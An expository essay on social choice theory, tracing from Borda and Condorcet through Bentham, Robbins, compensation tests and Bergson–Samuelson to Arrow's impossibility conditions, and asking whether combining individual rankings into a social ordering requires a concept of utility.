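# Aggregating individual preference orders into a social ordering, and whether this requires a concept of utility

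## What it means to turn many rankings into one

Social choice theory studies how groups can reach decisions or judgments that take account of what their members want. It began in France shortly before the Revolution, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet examined voting methods mathematically, and took its modern form around 1950 in the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Its central question, as the economist Amartya Sen put it in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), is how anyone can reach cogent judgments about a society whose members differ so much in their preferences, concerns and predicaments. In one precise version of the question, each person ranks the options from best to worst, and the task is to derive a single ranking for the group from these rankings. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this task requires a concept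 of utility, roughly a measure of how well off each option would leave each person, or whether the rankings are enough.

The economist David Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, gives a case in which the disagreement matters. He imagines choosing between two options, x and y, on behalf of five kindergarten children. Four of them strictly prefer x and the fifth strictly prefers y. Knowing only this, he sides with the four. Then he learns what the options involve. Each of the four gets to choose 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness. Under y she gets treatment and recovers, and under x she dies a long and terrifying death. Pearce switches to y at once, and most people would too, even though none of the five rankings has changed.

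Pearce grants the objection that the messenger has described the options more fully without revealing anything new about anybody's preferences. He therefore offers a second version, in which the messenger reports only how the children answered. The first four seemed bored by the question, guessed that x would be better and asked to go back to playing. The fifth said that y would be all right, but that x would throw her into a crisis from which she would probably never emerge. All five rankings are again unchanged, and Pearce still feels drawn towards y, though less strongly. He wants to know what each option would be like for each child, and he regards a ranking as only a "shadow" of that. Even the messenger's fuller description of the options doesn't settle the matter, because the sick child might be so depressed that she scarcely prefers life to death. Pearce's guess still shifts, since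 this is unlikely.

### Alternatives, orders and profiles

The options being ranked are called *alternatives*, and they can be candidates, policies or distributions of goods. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) takes them to be whole states of society, each a complete description of who owns what, how much work each person does, and how much the community spends on collective activities, including statues of famous men. Alternatives must exclude one another. Having a dog and having a cat are not alternatives in this sense, because a person can have both.

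A *preference order* is one person's ranking of all the alternatives, with ties allowed. It has to meet two requirements.

An individual's preference order must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who prefers soup to both salad and a sandwich, and is indifferent between the salad and the sandwich, has a complete order over the three. Completeness can fail for weightier choices. A stock example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is the person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. That person neither prefers one outcome to the other nor is indifferent between them.

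It must also be transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A breaks this rule. Suppose she starts with A and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. Ordinary people may well break the rule too. If a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker may be indifferent between every pair of neighbours but clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Arrow nevertheless assumed both requirements as part of what he meant by calling people rational.

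A *profile* is a list with one preference order for each person. In the kindergarten, the profile has four orders with x on top and one with y on top. A *social ordering* is a ranking for the group as a whole, and it too must be complete and transitive. The *aggregation problem* is to find a rule that assigns a social ordering to every profile. It is also called the projection problem, because *The Nature of Individual Choices* (Shabani, 2010) describes the field as centred on the "projection" of individual preference orders onto a social one.

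Requiring a rule to handle every profile makes the problem harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) stresses that the search for a rule comes after the people and the alternatives are fixed but before anyone knows what the people prefer. The rule must therefore work for whatever preferences they turn out to have. A rule, in this setting, is just a pairing of profiles with outcomes, so two methods of counting that give the same result for every profile are the same rule.

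Many rules can turn individual orders into a social ordering. Three alternatives admit 13 different orders, counting those with ties, so two people can produce 13 × 13 = 169 profiles. A rule may pair each profile with any of the 13 orders, so there are 13 to the power 169 possible rules, a number with 189 digits. Most are absurd; some return the same social ordering whatever the two people think, and one copies the first person's order. The difficulty is finding an acceptable rule, and theorists usually approach it by listing conditions that such a rule would meet and checking which rules meet them all. Arrow proved that no rule meets all the conditions on one short and plausible-looking list.

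What counts as acceptable depends partly on the purpose. A returning officer, for example, wants to settle an election from ballots, while a planner wants to judge which state of society is better for the people in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, using rankings alone may be easier to defend in voting, where officials often cannot get more information from voters, than in the planner's kind of evaluation. Pearce is in the planner's position when deciding for the five children.

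### What numbers can add to a ranking

Economists often represent a preference order by giving each alternative a number, with higher numbers for preferred alternatives. If someone prefers x to y and y to z, the numbers (3, 2, 1) represent that order, and so do (100, 99, 1). The two triples are equivalent as *ordinal* utility because only the order of the numbers has meaning.

As *cardinal* utilities, (3, 2, 1) and (100, 99, 1) differ, because a cardinal scale also allows the gaps between numbers to be compared. In (3, 2, 1) the step from z up to y is as large as the step from y up to x. In (100, 99, 1) it is 98 times as large, so y is nearly as good as x and z is far behind. Temperature works the same way. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C, and this remains true after conversion to Fahrenheit. The zero point and the size of the unit may vary on such a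 scale, so replacing each number u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, preserves the ratios between gaps. For example, (50, 40, 30) carries the same cardinal information as (3, 2, 1), with a = 10 and b = 20, but no choice of a and b turns (3, 2, 1) into (100, 99, 1).

An *interpersonal comparison* compares one person's welfare with another's, where welfare means how good an alternative is for someone, whatever that consists in. We can compare levels of welfare, asking whether Ann is worse off than Ben, or differences in welfare, asking whether Ann would gain more than Ben would lose.

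Let Ann's welfare be 2 under x and 3 under y, and let Ben's be 9 under x and 5 under y. Ann prefers y, Ben prefers x, and their rankings alone give no reason to favour either alternative. Now suppose the numbers are comparable between them. If x were replaced by y, Ann would gain 1 and Ben would lose 4, so an observer who weighs gains against losses chooses x. But Ann is worse off than Ben under both alternatives, and she does better under y, so an observer concerned for the worst-off person chooses y. The two observers agree about all the facts, but the first compares changes in welfare and the second compares levels.

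It is possible to have either kind of comparison without the other, as two alterations to the numbers show:

| Welfare numbers | Ann under x | Ann under y | Ben under x | Ben under y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Ann's numbers raised by 10 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Shared scale stretched unevenly | 2 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

Raising Ann's numbers by 10 leaves her gain at 1 and Ben's loss at 4, but Ben is now worse off than Ann. Stretching the shared scale keeps the four numbers in their original order, so Ann is still worse off under both alternatives, but her gain is now 28 and Ben's loss is 1. In all three rows Ann prefers y and Ben prefers x, so the rankings alone do not distinguish the rows.

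Giving each person a separate cardinal scale does not help either, since the scales may use different units. Shabani's model, though designed for another purpose, illustrates this. It treats a person as a set of objectives and an alternative as the set of objectives it would fulfil, and utility depends on the overlap. Suppose one person has one objective, another has three, and an alternative fulfils all of them. The two people score 1 and 3 if utility is the number of objectives met, but both score 1 if it is the share met. Switching from numbers to shares divides each person's scores by a constant, so it changes neither anyone's ranking nor the ratios of the gaps between one person's scores. It does change the comparison between people, and something other than their preferences has to decide which version is right. Anyone who denies that such comparisons are possible holds that we cannot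 say how much more strongly one person must want something to offset another's wanting the opposite.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Economists have used the word "utility" for more than one thing, which makes the discussion harder to follow. The philosopher John Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how its meaning changed. In plain English the word means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Later economists applied it to the person instead of the object, so that someone's utility came to mean that person's own good, or welfare.

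The other meaning of utility is technical. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, explains that in most of economic theory a person's utility is the value of a function that represents that person's preferences. One thing has more utility than another if and only if the person prefers it, so utility in this sense is a number that marks a place in an order. People with consistent preferences therefore maximise utility by definition, even if they prefer what is bad for them.

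The two meanings of "utility" coincide only if people always prefer what is better for themselves. A wealthy voter who thinks incomes should be more equal might prefer a tax that will make her worse off. A utility number representing her preferences would then be higher with the tax, even though her welfare would be lower. Broome objects that using one word for both meanings encourages economists to overlook such cases and infer "it is better for her" from "she prefers it". He wants everyone to say "good" or "wellbeing" when that is what they mean.

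### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who thinks that aggregation requires utility may have any of three things in mind.

The claim about reasons is that a single person's ranking must be justified by how good the alternatives are for that person. Shabani writes that the justification of preference orders begins with the concept of utility, and that a person prefers one alternative to another if its utility is higher. Arrow did not require this, and in his framework people may order social states "by whatever standards" they think relevant. In his examples, one person cares only about relative income and another ranks societies by how equal they are, and both rankings count as preference orders.

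According to the claim about information, a rule that combines only rankings, however people arrive at them, leaves out something on which an acceptable social ordering must depend, such as the size of gains and losses or who is worse off. Sen points out that utilitarian economists routinely compared different people's gains and losses, a kind of information that Borda and Condorcet had not dealt with directly. Arrow took the opposite view in 1950, assuming that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics, so that a preference order describes a person's tastes completely. Pearce quotes this assumption and says he cannot make sense of it. But the claim about information is stronger than the view that more information would be welcome. Pearce urgently wants more information, yet argues that a rational observer who had only rankings could order the alternatives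 well enough.

The claim about standing is that preferences should count in a social decision because they track welfare. On this view, people tend to want what is good for them, and their good is what matters. A rival view is that people have a right to a say in how their society is run, whether or not they use it to their own advantage. Arrow leaned this way when he required "citizens' sovereignty", under which no social preference may be taboo if everyone shares it. He applied this requirement to people's values as well as to their tastes in consumption, but he thought the question was still open. He observed that there is no formal difference between a landowner's dislike of factory smoke and his distaste for heathenism on another continent, and that counting one while ignoring the other is already a value judgment.

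Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. One democrat may accept only the claim about reasons, thinking that sensible people rank alternatives by what is good for them, but that a fair rule needs only ranked ballots and that a foolish ballot is as binding as a prudent one because citizens have an equal right to decide. Another democrat may accept only the claim about information. This democrat lets citizens rank on any ground they like and agrees about their right to decide, but objects that ranked ballots give the mildly interested and the desperate the same weight, and so wants to know how strong people's preferences are without having any theory of their welfare. A planner may accept only the claim about standing, treating a ranking formed out of sheer habit as being as good as any other, and consulting it because habit mostly leads people to what is good for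 them. The planner may also be content with the rankings alone and ask for no numbers.

People could also have different reasons for switching in the kindergarten case. Pearce switches to y because of what x would be like for the fifth child. Someone else might switch because a sick child has a right to treatment that no number of toys can outweigh, and such a right is not a measure of anyone's welfare.

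## From summing happiness to bare rankings, 1781 to 1947

### Borda's points and the merit behind them

Borda, a military engineer, pointed out that when each voter names only a favourite, a candidate whom most voters rank last can win, because the ballots don't show how voters rank the other candidates. In *On elections by ballot*, he proposed that each voter rank all the candidates and that each candidate receive points by place. With three candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. The totals put all the candidates in order. Voting theorists now call this method the Borda count.

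Borda described his scoring method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. The Academy printed his memoir in 1784, in its volume for 1781, a date that Brian (2008) calls a fake. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, credits the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa with proposing the same method in 1434 for choosing Holy Roman emperors.

Borda's example has 21 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
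|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

If voters name only their favourites, A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. If a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, the order is reversed: A gets 8 × 3 + 13 × 1 = 37, B gets 7 × 3 + 7 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 42, and C gets 6 × 3 + 14 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 47. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third.

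Borda valued a second place exactly midway between a first and a third. He supposed that each voter sees some degree of merit in each candidate, and that the ballot shows only the order of these degrees. On a ballot reading A, B, C, the merit of B could lie anywhere between the other two, and Borda put it halfway because nobody has a reason to place it nearer to A than to C. He added that, because the voters are equals, a given place must stand for the same degree of merit on every ballot. Placing B halfway turns a ranking into a cardinal scale, and giving each place the same merit on every ballot makes the scales comparable between people. Merit here is a voter's opinion of a candidate and not the voter's own welfare, but Borda was already assuming the two kinds of information that rankings lack.

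His guess about the steps is reasonable, but it depends on how one models ignorance of the candidates' merits. If merits fall independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the best, middle and worst of three candidates have average merits of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average steps are equal for any number of candidates. If merits follow a bell curve, the average gaps among four candidates are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73 standard deviations, so the top and bottom steps should be larger than the middle one.

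In Borda's own election, the guess could be far off without changing the winner. If a first place scores 1, a second place s and a third place 0, then A gets 8, B gets 7 + 7s and C gets 6 + 14s, so C wins whenever s is greater than 1/7. All three tie at exactly 1/7, a value that Barnett (2021) sets as an exercise in *The French Connection*.

The points also depend on honest ballots, because a voter can hurt their favourite's chief rival by ranking the rival last. Borda said his method was only for honest men. The Institut de France, which replaced the Academy after the Revolution, adopted the method in 1796 and abandoned it in 1800.

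### Condorcet's cycle and his objection to points

Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, arranged for the printing of Borda's memoir and then argued against its method in a long book of 1785 on probability and voting. He wanted to compare candidates two at a time, using the ranked ballots, and to elect whoever beat each of the others. But sometimes nobody does. Take three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
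- Voter 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Voter 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

A beats B by 2 to 1 (voters 1 and 3), B beats C by 2 to 1 (voters 1 and 2), and C beats A by 2 to 1 (voters 2 and 3). Each voter's order is transitive, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, like those of the stamp collector who paid to end up with her original stamp. Majority voting on pairs therefore does not produce a social ordering for this profile. If the group votes on one pair and then matches the winner against the remaining candidate, the candidate who enters last always wins, so whoever sets the sequence picks the result. Condorcet's own example had 60 voters, with majorities of 33 to 27 for A over B, 42 to 18 for B over C, and 35 to 25 for C over A.

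The cycle troubled Condorcet less than it troubles modern readers. He thought of a vote as a judgment about which candidate or law would best serve the common good, so he took a cycle as a sign of uncertainty among the voters and looked for the option most likely to be correct. This approach assumes that the voters are trying to find a right answer, so it does not apply when they simply want different things. Even when there is a right answer, the case for pairwise voting is less secure than Condorcet hoped. McLean reports a finding by the Scottish economist Duncan Black that the Borda winner is the better guide to the right answer when each voter is only slightly more likely than not to be right.

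Condorcet's objection to points uses 81 voters and three candidates, whom he later called Peter, Paul and Jack:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21. But if first, second and third places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, Paul wins with 109 points to Peter's 101 and Jack's 33. Condorcet complained that the points mix up votes comparing Peter with Paul and votes comparing either of them with Jack, and that a method relying on such "irrelevant factors" is bound to go wrong. McLean dates this statement to 1788, but Barnett shows that the table already appears in the book of 1785. Paul still wins if the steps between places change in size. If a first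 place earns 1 point, a second place s and a third place 0, Peter gets 31 + 39s and Paul gets 39 + 31s, so Paul leads for every s below 1.

Paul's lead of 8 points comes from where voters placed Jack. Of the 41 voters who prefer Peter to Paul, only one puts Jack between them, which makes 42 steps in Peter's favour. Of the 40 who prefer Paul, ten put Jack between them, which makes 50 steps in Paul's favour. On Borda's reasoning, a voter who puts Jack between the two probably sees a wider gap between them. Condorcet thought Jack was irrelevant to the choice between Peter and Paul. Borda and Condorcet thus disagreed about whether a social ranking should respond to how strongly people prefer one candidate to another, even though the ballots give only weak evidence of this, and that evidence depends on who happens to stand. The dispute continues, and the economist Eric Maskin sides with Borda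 on this point in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*.

### Bentham, Edgeworth and the sum of happiness

Bentham, writing in the same decade as Borda, started with amounts instead of inferring them from rankings as Borda had. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he told legislators to estimate the pleasures and pains an act would cause each person, considering factors such as intensity and duration, then subtract each person's pains from their pleasures and add up the results. On this view, a person has reason to rank x above y if x would bring them more happiness, and society has reason to do so if x would bring more happiness in total.

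A century later, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring this sum in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all such increases as equal, whoever has them. But he thought that some people have a greater capacity for pleasure than others, so the largest total might require giving those people more income rather than giving everyone the same.

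Summing always yields a social ordering, because each alternative gets a single number and numbers cannot run in a circle. Give Condorcet's three voters some amounts of happiness that fit their rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 13 | 15 | 9 |

The social ordering is B, then A, then C. A majority still prefers A to B, but voter 1 would gain only 1 and voter 3 only 3 from having A instead, while voter 2 would lose 6.

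This procedure needs cardinal utilities in a unit that everyone shares. If voter 3's happiness was recorded in units four times too large, the correct figures are 12, 0 and 16. The voter's ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between options are unchanged, but the sums become 22, 15 and 21, and B drops from first place to last. Shifting one person's zero point does not affect the social ranking, because it changes every sum equally. The procedure also rests on an ethical assumption, since someone who cared about equality could accept every figure in the table and still refuse to rank by the total.

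Bentham knew that measuring different people's happiness in a common unit was open to objection. According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Robbins later claimed to have found evidence that Bentham recognised comparisons between people as a convention. In a manuscript, Bentham likened adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears, but he kept doing it because he thought political reasoning could not proceed otherwise.

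Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 book founded welfare economics as a separate field, kept the older meaning of utility. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he defined it as satisfaction and distinguished it from the intensity of desire, since people sometimes want things that turn out not to satisfy them. On this definition, a person's ranking is fallible evidence about their utility.

The best-known practical use of the sum was to argue for redistribution. An extra pound seems to do less for a rich person than for a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor should raise the total, provided it does not reduce production much. Suppose welfare is the square root of income, and a rich man has 100 and a poor man 4. A transfer of 12 lowers the rich man's welfare from 10 to about 9.4 and raises the poor man's from 2 to 4, so the total rises by about 1.4.

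### How economists dropped the amounts

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto noticed that economists did not need amounts of satisfaction to explain what people buy. Edgeworth had assumed utility and used it to derive the combinations of goods between which a person is indifferent. Pareto instead took those combinations as given and treated utility as merely ordinal.

Two sets of numbers, u and v, represent the same ranking exactly when v is a strictly increasing function of u. Murillo Pugès (2020) proves this in *Preferences, Social Choice and Theories of Justice*. Applying a strictly increasing function to u preserves every comparison, so the new numbers still represent the ranking. Conversely, if u and v both represent the ranking, then u is higher for one alternative than for another exactly when v is, so matching each value of u with the corresponding value of v gives a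 strictly increasing function.

For someone who always prefers more income to less, the square root of income, income itself and the square of income are therefore equally good utility functions. Each extra pound adds less utility than the one before under the first function, the same amount under the second, and more under the third. We therefore cannot tell from a ranking of incomes whether marginal utility, the utility added by one more unit, is falling. The argument for redistribution depends on marginal utility falling, so a ranking alone cannot support it, even before anyone compares the rich man's utility with the poor man's.

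John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, rebuilt the theory of demand by replacing marginal utility with the rate at which a person would give up one good for another and stay equally satisfied. This rate does not change when utility is relabelled. Suppose that u is the quantity of bread multiplied by the quantity of wine, and that someone has 4 loaves and 2 bottles. The marginal utilities are 4 for wine and 2 for bread, so at the margin a bottle of wine is worth two loaves. If we square u, the marginal utilities become 64 and 32, but their ratio is still 2 because the relabelling multiplies both by the same factor.

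Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed to start from purchases alone. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she should not buy y on another occasion when she could afford x. This consistency condition replaces any assumption about what goes on in her head, and utility becomes a summary of her choices. Explaining her choice of x by its greater utility would then be circular. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether utility in some richer sense can justify a ranking.

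Replacing measurable utility with preference rankings clearly improved the theory of consumer choice, because it gave the same predictions from weaker assumptions. But predicting bread sales without measuring satisfaction does not show that satisfaction can't be measured, or that a government can choose a tax without measuring it.

### Robbins on comparing two minds

Even someone who rejects all of this and believes that each person's satisfaction has a definite size can deny that anyone can compare the sizes across people. Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics attacked that comparison in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He began from the fact that economists can find out what people prefer, by asking how much pork they would buy at various prices or by watching them at the market. But in a passage that Scarantino quotes, Robbins held that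 no test can establish how large one person A's satisfaction is compared with another person B's. A blood test would measure blood, not satisfaction, and A cannot look into B's mind.

Robbins admitted that we make such comparisons every day, but he took the assumptions behind them to be conventions because they have varied so much between times and places. The rich man might get five times as much satisfaction from any income as the square root formula gives, and we could not tell this from his purchases. His loss from the transfer would then be about 3.1, more than the poor man's gain of 2.

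Robbins saw a second gap in the argument for redistribution. Even if the transfer did increase total satisfaction, concluding that anyone ought to make it would require the further premise that society should increase the total. He held that no statement of fact can establish what ought to be. Economists could trace the consequences of a tariff or a minimum wage, but he considered economics "neutral as between ends".

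Robbins's position was narrower than the one later economists often drew from it. In the preface to a later edition, he wrote that comparing or adding up different people's satisfactions "involves judgments of value rather than judgments of fact", and that such judgments lie beyond positive science. He did not forbid anyone to make them. He thought it greatly desirable that economists should reflect on ethics, just as botanists may have opinions about the layout of gardens. He was also willing to accept that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is convenient, and even that societies run on any other assumption are unstable. But he felt "unutterable fury" at the suggestion that science had shown people to be equal in this respect.

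Robbins returned to the subject in 1938 with *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a short reply to the economist Roy Harrod, in which he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". He recalled the story of a Brahmin who, after hearing Bentham's doctrine explained, declared himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could think of no way to prove him wrong. In politics he described himself as a provisional utilitarian who counted people equally. Mises Wire, published by an institute whose tradition wants interpersonal comparisons banned from welfare economics, acknowledges that Robbins did not dismiss them as meaningless. Arrow's later statement that they have "no meaning", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a much stronger claim. Robbins seems closer to a group of economists, identified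 by Drakopoulos (1989) in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, who regarded comparisons as normative but accepted them as a basis for policy.

Robbins's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that nobody can test a comparison of two people's satisfaction to the claim that the comparison is a value judgment. Nobody can test a claim about what a particular Roman soldier dreamed on a particular night, but it is still a claim of fact. If A's satisfaction has a size, then whether it exceeds B's may likewise be a fact that we can only guess at. Robbins could answer that when a government must act without enough evidence, the guess it adopts reflects its values, as the Brahmin's did. That seems right about many actual comparisons, but it makes them value judgments because of how people arrive at them, not because of what they state. Mongin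 (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, thinks that Robbins's general case for separating the two fields also fails. On his reading, Robbins relied on the neutrality of science about ends and on the gap between "is" and "ought", and neither supports so strong a conclusion.

Most reviewers in the 1930s disliked the *Essay*, according to Scarantino, but within a few years leading economists were looking for ways to judge policies without comparing different people's utility.

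### Unanimity and hypothetical compensation

Rankings alone are enough to judge x better than y if everyone ranks x at least as high as y and someone ranks it higher. Economists then call x a Pareto improvement on y. This relation is transitive but far from complete, because a single objector can block it. If five people each rank two alternatives by tossing a coin, they all agree only one time in 16. With twenty people, they all agree about one time in 524,000. An alternative is also not necessarily good just because no Pareto improvement on it exists. If one person owns everything and would hate to give any of it up, any redistribution would make that person worse off.

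In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor, a former student of Robbins, argued that economists could recommend a policy without weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, provided that the gainers could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. His example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain. Repeal made landlords poorer, but everyone else gained from cheaper bread. Kaldor said that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was a political question. Hicks took up the idea in the same year, and their approach became known as the New Welfare Economics.

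Tibor Scitovsky found a flaw in it in 1941. Suppose that Ann and Ben each like to have some bread and some wine. Ann would most like one loaf and one bottle, next two loaves, and last a single loaf. Ben would also most like one of each, next two bottles, and last a single bottle. Society can be in either of two states:

| | Ann has | Ben has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State x | 2 loaves | 1 bottle | 2 loaves, 1 bottle |
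| State y | 1 loaf | 2 bottles | 1 loaf, 2 bottles |

Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y. After a move from x to y, Ben could give Ann one of his two bottles. She would then have a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to the two loaves she had in x, and he would have one bottle, as he did in x. Ann would be better off than in x and Ben no worse off, so y passes the test against x.

The move back from y to x also passes the test. Ann gains a loaf, which she could give to Ben. He would then have a loaf and a bottle, which he prefers to the two bottles he had in y, and she would have one loaf, as she did in y. Each state therefore counts as better than the other.

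The contradiction arises because the two states contain different goods, and the goods in each state can be redistributed so that both people prefer the result to the other state's actual distribution. Scitovsky proposed counting a move as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse move fails. This removes the contradiction here because neither move counts as an improvement. W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that the stricter test can still produce cycles among several alternatives.

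Every version of the compensation test has a simpler problem. If the gainers do pay, the result is an ordinary Pareto improvement, and economists need no new test to approve of it. If they do not pay, the losers may be destitute and the gainers rich, and it is hard to see why a payment that nobody makes should justify the change. Mongin argues that the New Welfare Economics in any case conflicted with the separation of ethics from economics that Robbins had demanded. The unanimity rule itself, that a change is better if people prefer it, is already a value judgment.

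### The Bergson–Samuelson welfare function

Abram Bergson, in 1938, and Samuelson, in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), accepted that economists need a value judgment and asked only that they state it openly. In their approach, someone supplies a social ordering, and a function represents it by giving each state a number. The ordering usually respects unanimity, so the function takes the form W = F(u₁, u₂, … , uₙ), where each u represents one person's preferences and W rises whenever at least one u rises and none falls.

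F need not weigh amounts of utility against one another. Suppose Ann's utility is labelled 2 in state x and 1 in state y, and Ben's is labelled 1 in x and 2 in y. If W is Ben's number plus twice Ann's, it is 5 for x and 4 for y. Cubing Ann's numbers changes them to 8 and 1, but if W also changes, to Ben's number plus twice the cube root of Ann's, the totals are again 5 and 4. The factor of two therefore doesn't mean that Ann feels anything twice as keenly, since it is only part of a formula for a ranking that somebody had already chosen, in which x comes above y.

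For Samuelson, the ranking of social states could come from anyone, whether a benevolent despot, an egotist, a misanthrope or God, and the economist's job was to work out what followed from it. Some results hold for every ranking that respects unanimity. For example, no Pareto improvement is possible from the best available state. To choose among the many states that meet this condition, the economist has to know which ranking to use.

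Bergson and Samuelson also took people's preferences as fixed. They did not ask how the social ranking should change if Ann and Ben came to want different things. The aggregation problem calls for a rule that covers every profile of preferences, and Samuelson later quarrelled with Arrow over whether welfare economics needs one. Even for fixed preferences, their method leaves the choice between x and y to whoever supplies the ethical judgments. If W is instead Ann's number plus twice Ben's, y ranks above x by 5 to 4, and this function respects unanimity just as the first does. This leaves open what can settle a conflict between rankings if utility only labels a ranking.

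## Arrow's impossibility theorem, 1950 to 1951

Bergson and Samuelson left the ranking of social states to whoever supplies the ethical judgments, but Arrow wanted to derive it from the preferences of society's members. His *social welfare function* is a rule that assigns a social ordering to every profile, and he described it as a method for choosing which of Bergson's functions a society should use. He already knew that majority voting can produce cycles and that Kaldor's compensation test can favour x over y and y over x at once. In his 1950 article he asked whether a better rule exists, and he proved that any rule meeting a few natural conditions also fails to produce a consistent ordering for some profiles.

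Arrow's rules use only preference orders, which he took to describe people's tastes completely. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he called a person's utility "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and saw no sense in adding it to another person's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Bergson based his functions on what each person wants to consume, while Arrow started from people's values, including their opinions about fairness. Arrow placed himself in Bentham's tradition, in which the social good is built from individuals' desires, and contrasted it with a "Platonic" view in which the good does not depend on what anyone wants.

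### The conditions

Arrow revised his list of conditions for the second edition of the book in 1963, after the economist Julian Blau found an error in the first edition. The version that later writers use has five conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to give a result for every possible profile, because a society picks its rule before it knows what people will want. Arrow accepted that prior knowledge about preferences could reduce the number of profiles the rule must cover. If everyone cares only about the size of their own slice of a pie, for example, the rule need not cover profiles in which someone prefers a smaller slice.

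But selfishness alone narrows the range of possible preference orders less than one might expect. In an example from Arrow, two people share ten units each of two goods. The first person gets 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second gets the rest. Both want more of each good, but this doesn't determine how either ranks the three divisions, because switching from one division to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other. All 13 orders of the three divisions remain possible for each person.

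A social ordering must be complete and transitive. In 1950 Arrow defended this requirement by analogy with a rational consumer, who has one ranking of all the baskets of goods and picks the highest one she can afford as prices change. A town that has ranked a library, a park and a swimming pool could likewise take its second choice if the first proved impossible. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a society is not a person and need not be consistent like one. Arrow then offered a different defense, that transitivity keeps the outcome from depending on the path by which a group reaches it. In Condorcet's cycle, which violates transitivity, the candidate who enters last always wins.

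The *Pareto principle* requires society to rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. If every resident prefers the library to the park, the town must rank the library higher. Arrow wrote that the only people who could object are those with "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". In 1950 he had derived this principle from weaker ones. One was citizens' sovereignty, which a religious code would break by forbidding Sunday trading even if everyone wanted it. Another was positive association, which requires x to stay above y in society's ranking if x rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes.

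*Non-dictatorship* excludes any rule under which one person's strict preferences always become society's. Other people may still decide matters on which a dictator is indifferent. Arrow imposed the condition because he was looking for collective methods of choice, and dictatorship is not one. His definition concerns agreement, not power, so when the domain is restricted, someone who only follows others can count as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee that votes by majority, in which a man called Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Whatever he prefers has two votes out of three, so he is a dictator under Arrow's definition. This cannot happen with an unrestricted domain, because it includes profiles in which the dictator's preferences oppose everyone else's.

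### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Condorcet had objected to letting voters' opinions of Jack affect the choice between Peter and Paul. Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) generalizes this by requiring that the social ranking of any two alternatives x and y depend only on how each person ranks x against y. If each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both, even if the profiles differ elsewhere.

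Arrow defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives with the example of an election in which one candidate dies after voters have ranked them all. He argued that officials should strike the dead candidate's name from every ballot and count what remains. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then showed that a points system can violate the condition. Suppose two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8, y with 7 and w with 5. If y drops out and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7. Arrow found this especially strange because every voter ranks y below x.

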